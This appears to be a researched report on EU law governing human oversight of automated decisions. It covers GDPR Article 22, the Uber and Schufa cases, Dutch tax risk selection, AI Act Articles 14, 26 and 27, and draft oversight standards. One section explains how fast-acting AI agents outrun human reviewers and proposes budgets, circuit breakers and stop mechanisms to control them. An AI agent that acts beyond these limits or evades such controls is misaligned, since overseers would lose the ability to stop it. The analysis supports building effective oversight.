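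A counsellor's choice is also less visible than a loan refusal. A job-seeker in the low group receives no formal refusal that she could contest. She may never hear of a course that the service offers to someone with a better score. To show that the score decided her case, she would need to know how the service treated others.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The case began in France, where a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints of 171 French drivers to the country's data protection authority, the CNIL. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) dates the collective complaint to 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and the CNIL worked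 with it.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected signs of fraud or customer ratings that were too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Deactivation could become permanent if the ratings stayed low. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A detour or an uncompleted trip can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who never turned up, and software that has data only on the route or the cancellation may miss it.

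The Dutch regulator found what CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". A driver without an account could not earn anything through Uber, so the decisions had a significant effect. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Rijo calculates the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, and notes that the published summary does not divide it between the two breaches.

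Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and, according to Stanciuc, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports Uber as saying that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The two versions are difficult to reconcile, because "no longer" implies that Uber once did this. The regulator accepts that Uber has ended the infringements. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board records no final court decision.

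The parties dispute whether an employee reviewed the permanent deactivations, which is a question of fact. The temporary deactivations also raise a question of law. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court reasoned that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so did not affect a driver seriously enough for Article 22. The regulator's decision suggests otherwise. If it stands, a company cannot suspend a driver first and review the case afterwards unless an exception applies, because the driver loses income before anyone has considered the case. The later review would be human intervention under Article 22(3), which is a safeguard for lawful automated decisions, and could not turn the suspension into a human decision.

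If software detects that a thief is using a driver's account, an hour's delay for human review could harm both passengers and the driver. A controller might then rely on a law that authorises blocking the account immediately, or argue that the contract makes this necessary. The EU's rules on platform work now also regulate such decisions.

### Decisions in several stages

In both Schufa and the Austrian case, an automated step came before a human one. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had examined such arrangements in a 2021 article, *Is that your final decision?* They argued that Article 22 fits badly with processes that alternate between automated and human steps, and identified five complications.

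Selective automation is the easiest case to see. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications. Software rejects 9,000, and recruiters read the remaining 1,000 with care. Anyone who inspects the recruiters' work, or averages over the whole process, will find human judgement. But no person took part in rejecting the other 9,000. Article 22 gives a right to each individual, so careful review of some applications should not make up for the lack of review of others.

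A second complication is which step counts as the decision. Under Schufa, a preparatory step can be a decision if what follows depends heavily on it. That weakens the defence the employer might raise, that it decides only when it makes an offer and that filtering is preparation. An applicant whom the filter removes never reaches a later stage, so her case seems even clearer than OQ's.

Binns and Veale also asked whether "significant" refers to a decision's potential effects or its actual ones. A fraud filter may pass one customer in a fraction of a second and block the next for a week. If only actual effects count, the filter takes an Article 22 decision about the blocked customer but not about the other, although it processed both the same way. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens prefers to consider potential effects. It reads the Ola and Uber judgments to mean that a decision in somebody's favour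 can fall under the article if decisions of that type can affect people significantly.

Early automation can also rule out options without making the final choice. A system may show a caseworker only the three forms of support, out of eight available, with the highest predicted success. She chooses freely among the three, and a record of her reasons would look convincing, but the system has already excluded the other five. Asking whether she had authority to change the output does not help much if she never learns what it left out. For the same reason, the authors warned that focusing on the last step may distract from earlier steps that shape the result more. They doubted that courts and regulators could derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic systems.

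Dutch tax returns are a difficult case. Software selects some returns for a manual check, and the tax administration assesses the rest automatically. In April 2024, the state secretary for taxation asked the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether this needed new legislation. In its advice that October, the regulator treated the selection as a decision based on profiling for everyone, including people whose returns were not selected. If software marks 1% of cases as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

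Selection alone, however, does not usually affect a taxpayer significantly. In the regulator's view, neither ordinary extra effort nor a greater chance that the office will discover an error meets the threshold. Taxpayers whom the software does not select receive an automatic assessment, which does have legal effects. Dutch law allows public bodies to take such decisions if they are not based on profiling, and the regulator considered the amount of tax to be separate from the earlier risk selection. An official decides on the selected returns, so Article 22 does not in principle apply to those assessments, provided the official's involvement is meaningful.

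According to the regulator, that involvement comes after the automated decision and before its consequences. The official must be able to judge whether the software was right to select this person, and so must know how the selection rule works and how it affects the final result. The controller must also be able to account for this, so that the taxpayer can defend herself in court. The protection would fail if the tax office automatically stored the risk label or shared it for other purposes, because the label could then affect her elsewhere before anyone had checked it. The regulator considered that unlawful without specific legislation.

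This solution depends on officials actually reconsidering the selection. If they confirm nearly every suspicion, Schufa suggests that the selection itself determines what happens to the taxpayer. A member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the European interpretation was stricter than the regulator's (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, reported that the data protection regulator had raised three serious concerns about the administration's selection tools. One was that meaningful human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked for a plan under which significant consequences would take effect only after such involvement, and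 selection would not automatically have other significant consequences.

### What counts as evidence

The words "or had not been able to demonstrate it" matter because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies. Uber lost in 2023 largely because it lacked proof. A controller that wants to rely on human involvement should expect a court to ask who the reviewers were, what they knew, what information they had beyond the system's output, and whether the person concerned could tell the reviewers anything. Instructions and training will help its case, but they will not be enough if the results show that reviewers simply follow the system.

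The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote for the EU institutions it oversees, suggests what a useful record might contain. It includes questions about whether the task description expressly mentions the power to override, whether each shift has a maximum workload, and whether the institution logs and analyses every override. It also recommends testing from time to time how staff decide without the system. The EDPS warns that the checklist is a self-assessment tool and not a formal test of compliance, so an organisation could satisfy most of it and still lose in court.

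Override rates are ambiguous evidence of whether reviewers are checking a system's results. If reviewers change only one result in 200, they may be approving results unread, or the system may rarely be wrong. A high rate could mean careful review or a bad system. The planted errors in the Dutch draft help to distinguish these cases, because a reviewer who approves the false results is not checking.

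In Schufa, the Court treated lenders' almost always following a low score as a sign that the score decided the matter. It did not say what happens if a lender's staff study each file thoroughly and still agree with the score nearly every time because the score is good. Their decisions are human under the Working Party's test, but the score might still be an automated decision on a strict reading of "draws strongly". This conflict will arise more often as systems become more accurate.

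The Court also has not said how often a lender must follow a score for Article 22 to apply. "In almost all cases" was enough in Schufa, but it is unclear whether 80% would be, or whether a court should count only refusals. OQ's case was about people with insufficient scores, and a lender may follow low scores rigidly while treating high ones as only a starting point. It is also unclear how a credit bureau or software supplier should find out how heavily each customer relies on its output, and what it must do if a customer won't say.

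Uber's appeal may clarify whether a short suspension is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. It is less likely to show how much human review takes a decision outside Article 22, because the regulator found that there had been none.

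## What must a high-risk AI system let its overseer do?

Article 14 of the AI Act applies while the provider is still designing the system, whereas courts that apply Article 22 of the GDPR look back at what a reviewer did. Its first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable interface. The other four paragraphs state the purpose of oversight, divide the work between provider and deployer, list five things overseers must be able to do, and add a check for remote biometric identification. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties without rewriting them, and the European Commission's consolidated text marks no passage of the article as new or amended.

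### What oversight is for

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the provider did not intend but should expect. For example, the provider of a tool for ranking job applicants should expect some employers to let the tool reject the bottom half without anyone reading their applications.

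Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A person can handle some of these risks well. For example, a benefits officer may learn from a phone call that a family lost its income last week, before any database shows it. But an officer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that a model is slightly less accurate for older applicants, if the provider could not correct this even with all its data. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify. A provider that takes this seriously would check, for each remaining risk, what the overseer would see and what she could do about it in time.

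Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, such as a screen where an officer must confirm each refusal. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as an instruction that a second officer must read every refusal above a certain amount.

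Read literally, the phrase "either one or both" lets a provider comply through instructions alone, even when it could have built a safeguard into the product. The requirement that measures match the risk should rule this out for dangerous systems, but the article does not specify how dangerous a system must be.

### Who fills in the detail

Article 14 does not specify how many alerts an overseer can handle in an hour or how quickly a system must stop. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request and that providers can use them to demonstrate compliance. Providers have a strong reason to use them because, once the Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements it covers, as the Commission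 noted in its request to the standards organisations. A weak standard on oversight would therefore lower what Article 14 requires in practice.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is still writing that standard. In February 2026 VDE expected a single document, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split it, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists human oversight as a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German catalogue entry, gives 7 August as the draft's date and 7 October as the end of the comment period. A copy costs at least €105.20.

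CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the comment round ends in approval, the organisations skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, providers could be relying on a first version with known, uncorrected faults. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November for more transparency in how the standards are developed. A companion standard on quality management has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

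The European Commission has not yet explained Article 14 in guidelines. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and promise later guidelines on what such systems must do.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), wrote a guide to Article 14 as part of the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the Act's requirements under supervision. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as standards and Commission guidelines appear. Its two invented examples are a system that proposes how much public aid a family should get and a smart insulin pump.

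### Understanding and monitoring

The first of the five capabilities in paragraph 4 is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that the overseer can detect and deal with anomalies. For this, a designer has to provide a usable account of where the system performs badly, such as on incomplete files or for groups with little training data, and a view of the system's behaviour over time.

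The second is easy to neglect because most interfaces show one case at a time. If refusals of single parents doubled after a software update, an officer who handles forty files a week would probably not notice, but a simple chart of refusals by family type would show it. AESIA recommends that the officials who grant aid be told how accurately the system predicts social exclusion and how consistently it treats similar families, and that technicians get the same information in technical terms.

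The draft standard distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, according to DIN's published table of contents. Continuous monitoring depends on someone staying attentive while almost nothing happens. Alerts depend on the designer having foreseen what would go wrong, and an overseer who receives too many will start to dismiss them. Retrospective review may find the problem only after the families have gone without the money. The draft also has a clause on "overload and conflict".

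### Remaining aware of automation bias

The second capability is to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that to their knowledge this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, although people may also distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The legislative history does not explain why the Act singles out automation bias. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on the subject, but the reference was left out of the Act's recitals.

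Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although automation bias occurs at the deployer's premises. Many of its causes are there too, including tiredness, workload, training and whether the person has to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but it cannot prevent an employer from giving one officer two hundred files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's separate duties should also cover awareness of automation bias, although the Act's provisions on those duties do not mention it.

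Laux and Ruschemeier also saw a considerable risk that providers would treat the duty as merely one to notify users. A provider could add a line to the manual, or a pop-up that reminds users to think critically, and assume it had complied. They reject this reading because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that "effective" loses its meaning if nobody has to check whether the warning changed anything.

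AESIA proposes that the provider build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and that the deployer use it before launch and in training. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The Dutch regulator also suggested planting false results. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a false dose in a live system could reach a patient. That limit is sensible, but it weakens the test, because a doctor who knows she is in a training session may check more carefully than she would at the end of a night shift.

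A provider could also make overseers too distrustful of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty gives providers an incentive to encourage doubt, for example by displaying warnings that an output may be unreliable. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences when an overseer rejects a correct result. The legislators may have accepted this risk to keep people in charge, though the Act does not say so.

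### Proving that bias caused the error

Breaching Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, so it matters whether an authority could prove a breach. Courts infer states of mind such as criminal intent, but Laux and Ruschemeier identify particular difficulties with inferring awareness under Article 14.

Suppose an officer approves a wrongful refusal that the system recommended. She may have deferred to the system, or she may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake. A single decision rarely shows which happened. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, for instance with and without the machine's advice, but repeating this for one disputed case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight. An expert could read what the provider told overseers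 about automation bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. A record that the officer closed the file eleven seconds after opening it would be stronger evidence than her own recollection. Time stamps are available only if the system keeps adequate logs, which a separate article of the Act requires.

The other difficulty is that judging whether a decision was biased towards a wrong output requires knowing the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example. A provider states that its tool will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the provider's target. Yet inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination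 law also relies more on context than on fixed percentages. If the overseer accepts the list, she has overlooked an unfair output by the provider's measure, but a court might find that there was nothing to correct.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with the evidence on what reduces over-reliance. The draft standard has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the final version makes testing compulsory, it will require more than the text of Article 14 does.

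Some systems are exempt from this duty. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a tool for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a tool whatever its provider intended. Article 14, which addresses over-reliance, would not apply in that case.

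### Interpreting the output

Third, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.72 means little until the overseer knows what it measures. It could be the probability that a borrower will miss one payment within a year, the probability that she will never repay, or her position relative to other applicants. The designer therefore has to label the output, show how uncertain it is and give some indication of what produced it.

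AESIA recommends explaining how the system works in general before explaining the particular case, in language suited to the reader. It also recommends counterfactuals, which show what change in the data would have changed the result. An officer who learns that a family would have received the full amount with one fewer earner can check whether the second earner still has a job. Without the counterfactual, she would have to search the whole file for errors.

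Such explanations can mislead. Many come from a second, simpler calculation that approximates what the model did, so a list of three factors may leave out the one that mattered. An explanation can also sound so reasonable that the overseer stops checking the output. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". It does not require a provider to choose a model that people can readily understand over a slightly more accurate one that they cannot.

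### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

The fourth capability is to decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These verbs require different functions, and the draft standard has a separate clause for each. An officer disregards a recommendation when she decides the case without it. She overrides it when she enters €600 in place of the €400 that the system proposed. She reverses an output after it has taken effect. Reversal is the hardest function to build because, if the system has already sent a refusal, stopped a payment and informed another agency, changing one field in the database doesn't undo any of those actions.

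A designer can also allow overrides but discourage them, for example by letting staff accept an output with one click but requiring three screens and a written justification to reject it. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person did, which shows whether anyone ever disagrees. But as the Polish employment offices showed, staff who expect to answer for every logged change may stop making changes. Requiring a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections would reduce the difference between them, but would also slow everyone down.

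How important it is to be able to reverse a system's output depends on when a person intervenes. For most high-risk uses, AESIA recommends that someone validate each action before it takes effect. It is wary of systems that act first and let a person correct them afterwards, because the harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. This recommendation goes further than Article 14, and AESIA does not weigh the drawback that a person who must approve more outputs has less time for each.

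### Stopping in a safe state

The last capability is to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The AI Act does not define that phrase, though its meaning is fairly clear for a press or a saw.

A stop function needs a control that still works when the rest of the software has failed, and a plan for what happens next. AESIA recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. Without such a plan, an overseer may hesitate to stop the system. For example, if an office has reassigned its caseworkers since it bought the aid system, stopping the system leaves every family without a decision, including those in urgent need.

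Switching off some systems is dangerous. If a continuous insulin pump stopped, some patients would become seriously ill within hours. A safer design would return to a fixed dose that the doctor set in advance and sound an alarm. Annex III covers systems that rank emergency calls. Calls keep coming when the ranking stops, so the safe state might be a plain queue that dispatchers answer in order. The designer has to decide beforehand what the system should fall back to, and the overseer has to know what the stop button will do.

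The safe state can also depend on the fault. The fixed dose is a good fallback if the pump's dosing model has failed, but if the overseer presses stop because the patient's blood sugar is already dangerously low, that dose could lower it further. A single stop button may therefore not be enough. Article 14 allows for other controls because it covers intervening in the system's operation as well as interrupting it, so an overseer could pause one function while the rest continue.

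### Agents that act faster than people can follow

A stop button is useful only if the overseer can tell when to press it. That is difficult with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, such as searching databases, writing messages and changing records. Suppose a recruitment agent takes an action every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. An overseer who needs one minute to understand each action can examine 60 an hour, or 5%. By the time she notices that the agent has misread a job requirement, it may have rejected several hundred applicants.

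Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If a benefits agent has closed a family's old claim but not yet opened the new one, an immediate halt leaves the family without a claim. To reach a safe state, the agent would have to finish the switch or undo it. The designer would have to group actions that belong together and keep enough information to reverse them.

The draft standard has clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters expect systems that no person can interrupt in time. The obvious response is to build limits into the system. VDE describes the provider's duty as including constraints that the system cannot override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes "action control", which extends ordinary access control from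 the data an agent can reach to the tools it may use and what it may do with them, at the moment it acts. Its functions include "budget and breaker". For the recruitment agent, a budget might allow fifty rejections a day, and a breaker might pause it if it rejected an unusual share of applicants. The provider could also hold every rejection for a day before sending it, which would make an otherwise irreversible action reversible.

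With these measures, people set limits on the agent's actions instead of judging each action. It is unclear whether that satisfies Article 14. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and a limit that an engineer set months earlier is not oversight by a person during use. The case for compliance is stronger if the circuit breaker pauses the agent and someone then examines what happened. A strict authority might conclude that an agent must wait for approval before any action with serious consequences, as AESIA's advice implies. The deployer would then lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, but only on the actions where speed is most dangerous.

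Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so many agents will fall outside this debate. An agent that books meeting rooms is not high-risk, but it could become so if its provider offers it for screening job applicants. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, notes that the Commission's draft classification guidelines address agentic systems.

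### "Enabled, as appropriate and proportionate"

The opening words of paragraph 4 require the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to exercise each of the five capabilities.

The word "enabled" means that the provider only has to make it possible for an overseer to understand the system, and will not necessarily be in breach if a particular overseer never reads the instructions. An interface that enables a data scientist to spot a faulty output may not enable a caseworker with half a day's training to do so. Since the provider has to identify the intended users anyway, the sensible test is whether people like them can use the interface under realistic conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about effectiveness supports that reading, but no court has yet ruled on it.

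The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow the list to vary with the system. A tool that produces a credit score only on request hardly needs an elaborate stop button, because the bank can simply not request a score. The qualifier is more troubling if a provider uses it to avoid expense, for instance by arguing that good explanations would cost too much for a cheap product. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context, and does not mention the provider's costs, which suggests that a low price does not excuse poor oversight of a dangerous system. For most uses in Annex III, however, the provider assesses its own system's compliance before selling it, so the company that would pay for the oversight is also the first to judge what is proportionate.

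### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is stricter and requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

A second check helps only if the two people can make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If both are swayed by the same blurred image and the same "97% match" on the screen, the second reviewer may catch almost nothing, leaving the rate near one in ten. The designer should hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and perhaps hide the score from both until they have compared the faces. The draft standard has clauses on reviewers' independence and competence, and another on technically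 preventing unreviewed matches, which would mean that the software withholds a match until the review is complete.

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum covers cases in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A police force still needs two reviewers unless EU or national law treats that as disproportionate. Where it applies, the exception removes the requirement of separate verification "by at least two natural persons", which could mean that one reviewer is enough or that paragraph 5 no longer requires any.

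The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems, so the officer must at least be able to question and reject a match. Article 26 also prohibits the police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material. An officer who approves a match after only a glance might formally satisfy that rule, much as Uber's reviewers in Kraków were supposed to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

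## Who appoints the overseer, and who checks that oversight works?

Under the AI Act, the provider builds the controls that Article 14 requires, but the deployer chooses who uses them. If a city council buys a system that recommends how much housing benefit each applicant should get, the developer must explain how to oversee it, and the council must find people to do so. Whether an applicant gets the right amount may then depend on one officer noticing a wrong recommendation.

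### From the instructions to the overseer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which may be the only account of the system's weaknesses that the council receives. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may endanger people and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output.

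Article 26 of the Act sets out the council's own duties. A deployer must take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act defines none of these terms. For the council, competence would include knowing both benefit law and the system's limits, and an officer has authority if she can award a different amount from the one the system recommends. Support presumably includes enough time, and someone to ask when an output makes no sense.

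The Act is less clear about which side must ensure that overseers are competent. Under Recital 73, the measures that the provider identifies should, where appropriate, guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A software company cannot guarantee this for another organisation's staff. It can specify what they need to know and supply training material, on which the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause. But Article 26 makes the council responsible for choosing and preparing the overseers.

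The AI Act does not clearly require the council to have anyone oversee the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, points out that no provision expressly orders deployers to exercise oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and a deployer could read Article 26(2) as specifying only whom to assign if it chooses to have oversight. A careless provider might also leave oversight out of the instructions, and a deployer could then follow them without overseeing the system.

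The paper nevertheless concludes that the duty exists, because the instructions must describe oversight measures and the deployer must follow the instructions. Some deployers must also describe how they implement those measures, which would make little sense if the measures were optional. On this reading, a deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources lets it choose how to carry out oversight but not abandon it. This interpretation is more convincing, but a council whose instructions omit oversight would still have to work out for itself what to do.

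Appointing an overseer is also awkward if the deployer cannot give that person orders. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that deploy high-risk decision-support systems and rely on the judges using those systems to oversee them. A judge has ample authority to reject an output, but if a court administrator suspects that a judge accepts outputs too readily, judicial independence limits what the administrator can do. Legal training may not help judges much with oversight either. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that there was little research on how to improve judges' use of AI advice.

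### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure their staff's AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI, it has required them only to support the development of that literacy. The European Union justified the change in the Omnibus's recitals by saying that stringent obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

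A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, which requires an effort but not a particular result. The old article required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy "to their best extent", which was arguably also a duty of means, so the practical difference may be modest. However, organisations no longer have to aim for a sufficient level, so an employer that runs a short course for everyone could more easily argue that it has done enough, even if some staff learned little.

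The Omnibus did not amend Article 26(2), which requires a high-risk system's overseers to have the competence and training they need. A deployer could not excuse an incompetent overseer by pointing to Article 4's weaker rule for staff in general. However, Article 26 does not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act requires the council only to support its officers' AI literacy under Article 4, which already applies.

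Training also does not remove pressure to approve outputs quickly. Laux warned in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that overseers may have harmful incentives as well as too little competence. Article 26 does not mention incentives. A council could train its officers well and then judge them by how many files they close.

### When the deployer must stop using the system

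Article 14 gives the overseer a way to stop the system, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

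The council must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers deaths and injuries, but also malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. If the council discovered that the system had unlawfully disadvantaged disabled applicants, it might therefore have to report this even though nobody was physically hurt.

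The duty to suspend in Article 26(5) depends on a risk that arises from using the system "in accordance with the instructions". Suppose the instructions tell officers to read the whole file, but the council gives them too many cases to do so. The council would be in breach of Article 26(1), but Article 26(5) does not clearly require it to suspend the system, because the resulting errors come from not following the instructions.

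Suspension also depends on information reaching someone who can order it. An officer may notice that recommendations for single parents have become strange, but only a director can suspend the system. Article 26 does not require a reporting line between them, and it does not protect an officer from discipline if she interrupts a system that turns out to be working properly. A good manager would provide the reporting line and the protection, perhaps as part of the "necessary support".

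Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty differently, by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This spares them from following two overlapping sets of procedures, but the quality of monitoring for a credit-scoring system then depends partly on rules written for other purposes.

### Describing oversight in advance

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A private company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants usually does not need to do an assessment,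 even though its system is also high-risk.

The council would have to describe how it will use the system, how often, whom it may affect and how it could harm them. It would also have to describe how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change.

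Article 27 comes closest in the Act to making a deployer think about oversight in its own workplace. A council that has to write down who will check 3,000 claims a month may realise that it has too few officers. But the article requires only a description, so the council can describe a procedure without testing whether officers catch errors. In similar cases, it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, which probably has no first-hand knowledge of the council's workplace.

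The Omnibus reduced the paperwork by letting the council include or refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment that already cover the same points. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, must also develop a template questionnaire. A template makes assessments easier to compare, but also makes it easier to copy the same paragraph on oversight from one system's assessment to another's.

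### Where responsibility falls between two organisations

*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) analyses what the Commission's 2021 proposal required people to oversee, when they had to do it and who had to do it. The proposal contained little detail about who the overseers should be. It required users to follow the provider's instructions but not to assign competent people, a duty that legislators added later.

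The final Act still lets the provider decide much of what overseers examine and when. Except for remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not specify whether they examine every output, a sample or only the overall results, or whether they do so before or after an output takes effect. The provider identifies suitable measures, usually before it knows how many cases a given customer handles or how experienced that customer's staff are. The deployer knows these things but did not design the system.

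In a chapter published in May 2026, the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises the requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, working environment and understanding of the system, according to a summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026). She also cautions against assuming that adding a person automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

In the council's case, the Act treats Fink's categories of oversight conditions unevenly. It deals with authority fairly directly, since the officer must be able to reject an output and the council must give her the authority to do so. Comprehension depends on the provider's explanations and the council's training, and the Act regulates both. The working environment is mostly the council's responsibility, and there the Act mainly requires "necessary support".

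The rules on changing a system have a similar imbalance. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If the council removed a screen that makes officers confirm each refusal, that might well count as a substantial modification, because it could affect the system's compliance with Article 14. Keeping the screen but tripling each officer's caseload could harm oversight just as much, but it would not modify the system.

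The Act sets no maximum workload for overseers, no minimum time per case and no rate at which they must detect errors. The numbers in Articles 14 and 26 cover other requirements, such as that two people confirm a biometric match and that deployers normally keep logs for six months. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate, but nothing requires a provider or deployer to measure how accurate the system and its overseer are together.

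The draft European standard might add some detail. Besides the clauses on reaction time, overload and automation bias, DIN's table of contents lists one on reviewing oversight assignments and one on limits to the risk that remains when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. The headings do not show whether the standard sets numerical limits. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so a single limit for every system is unlikely.

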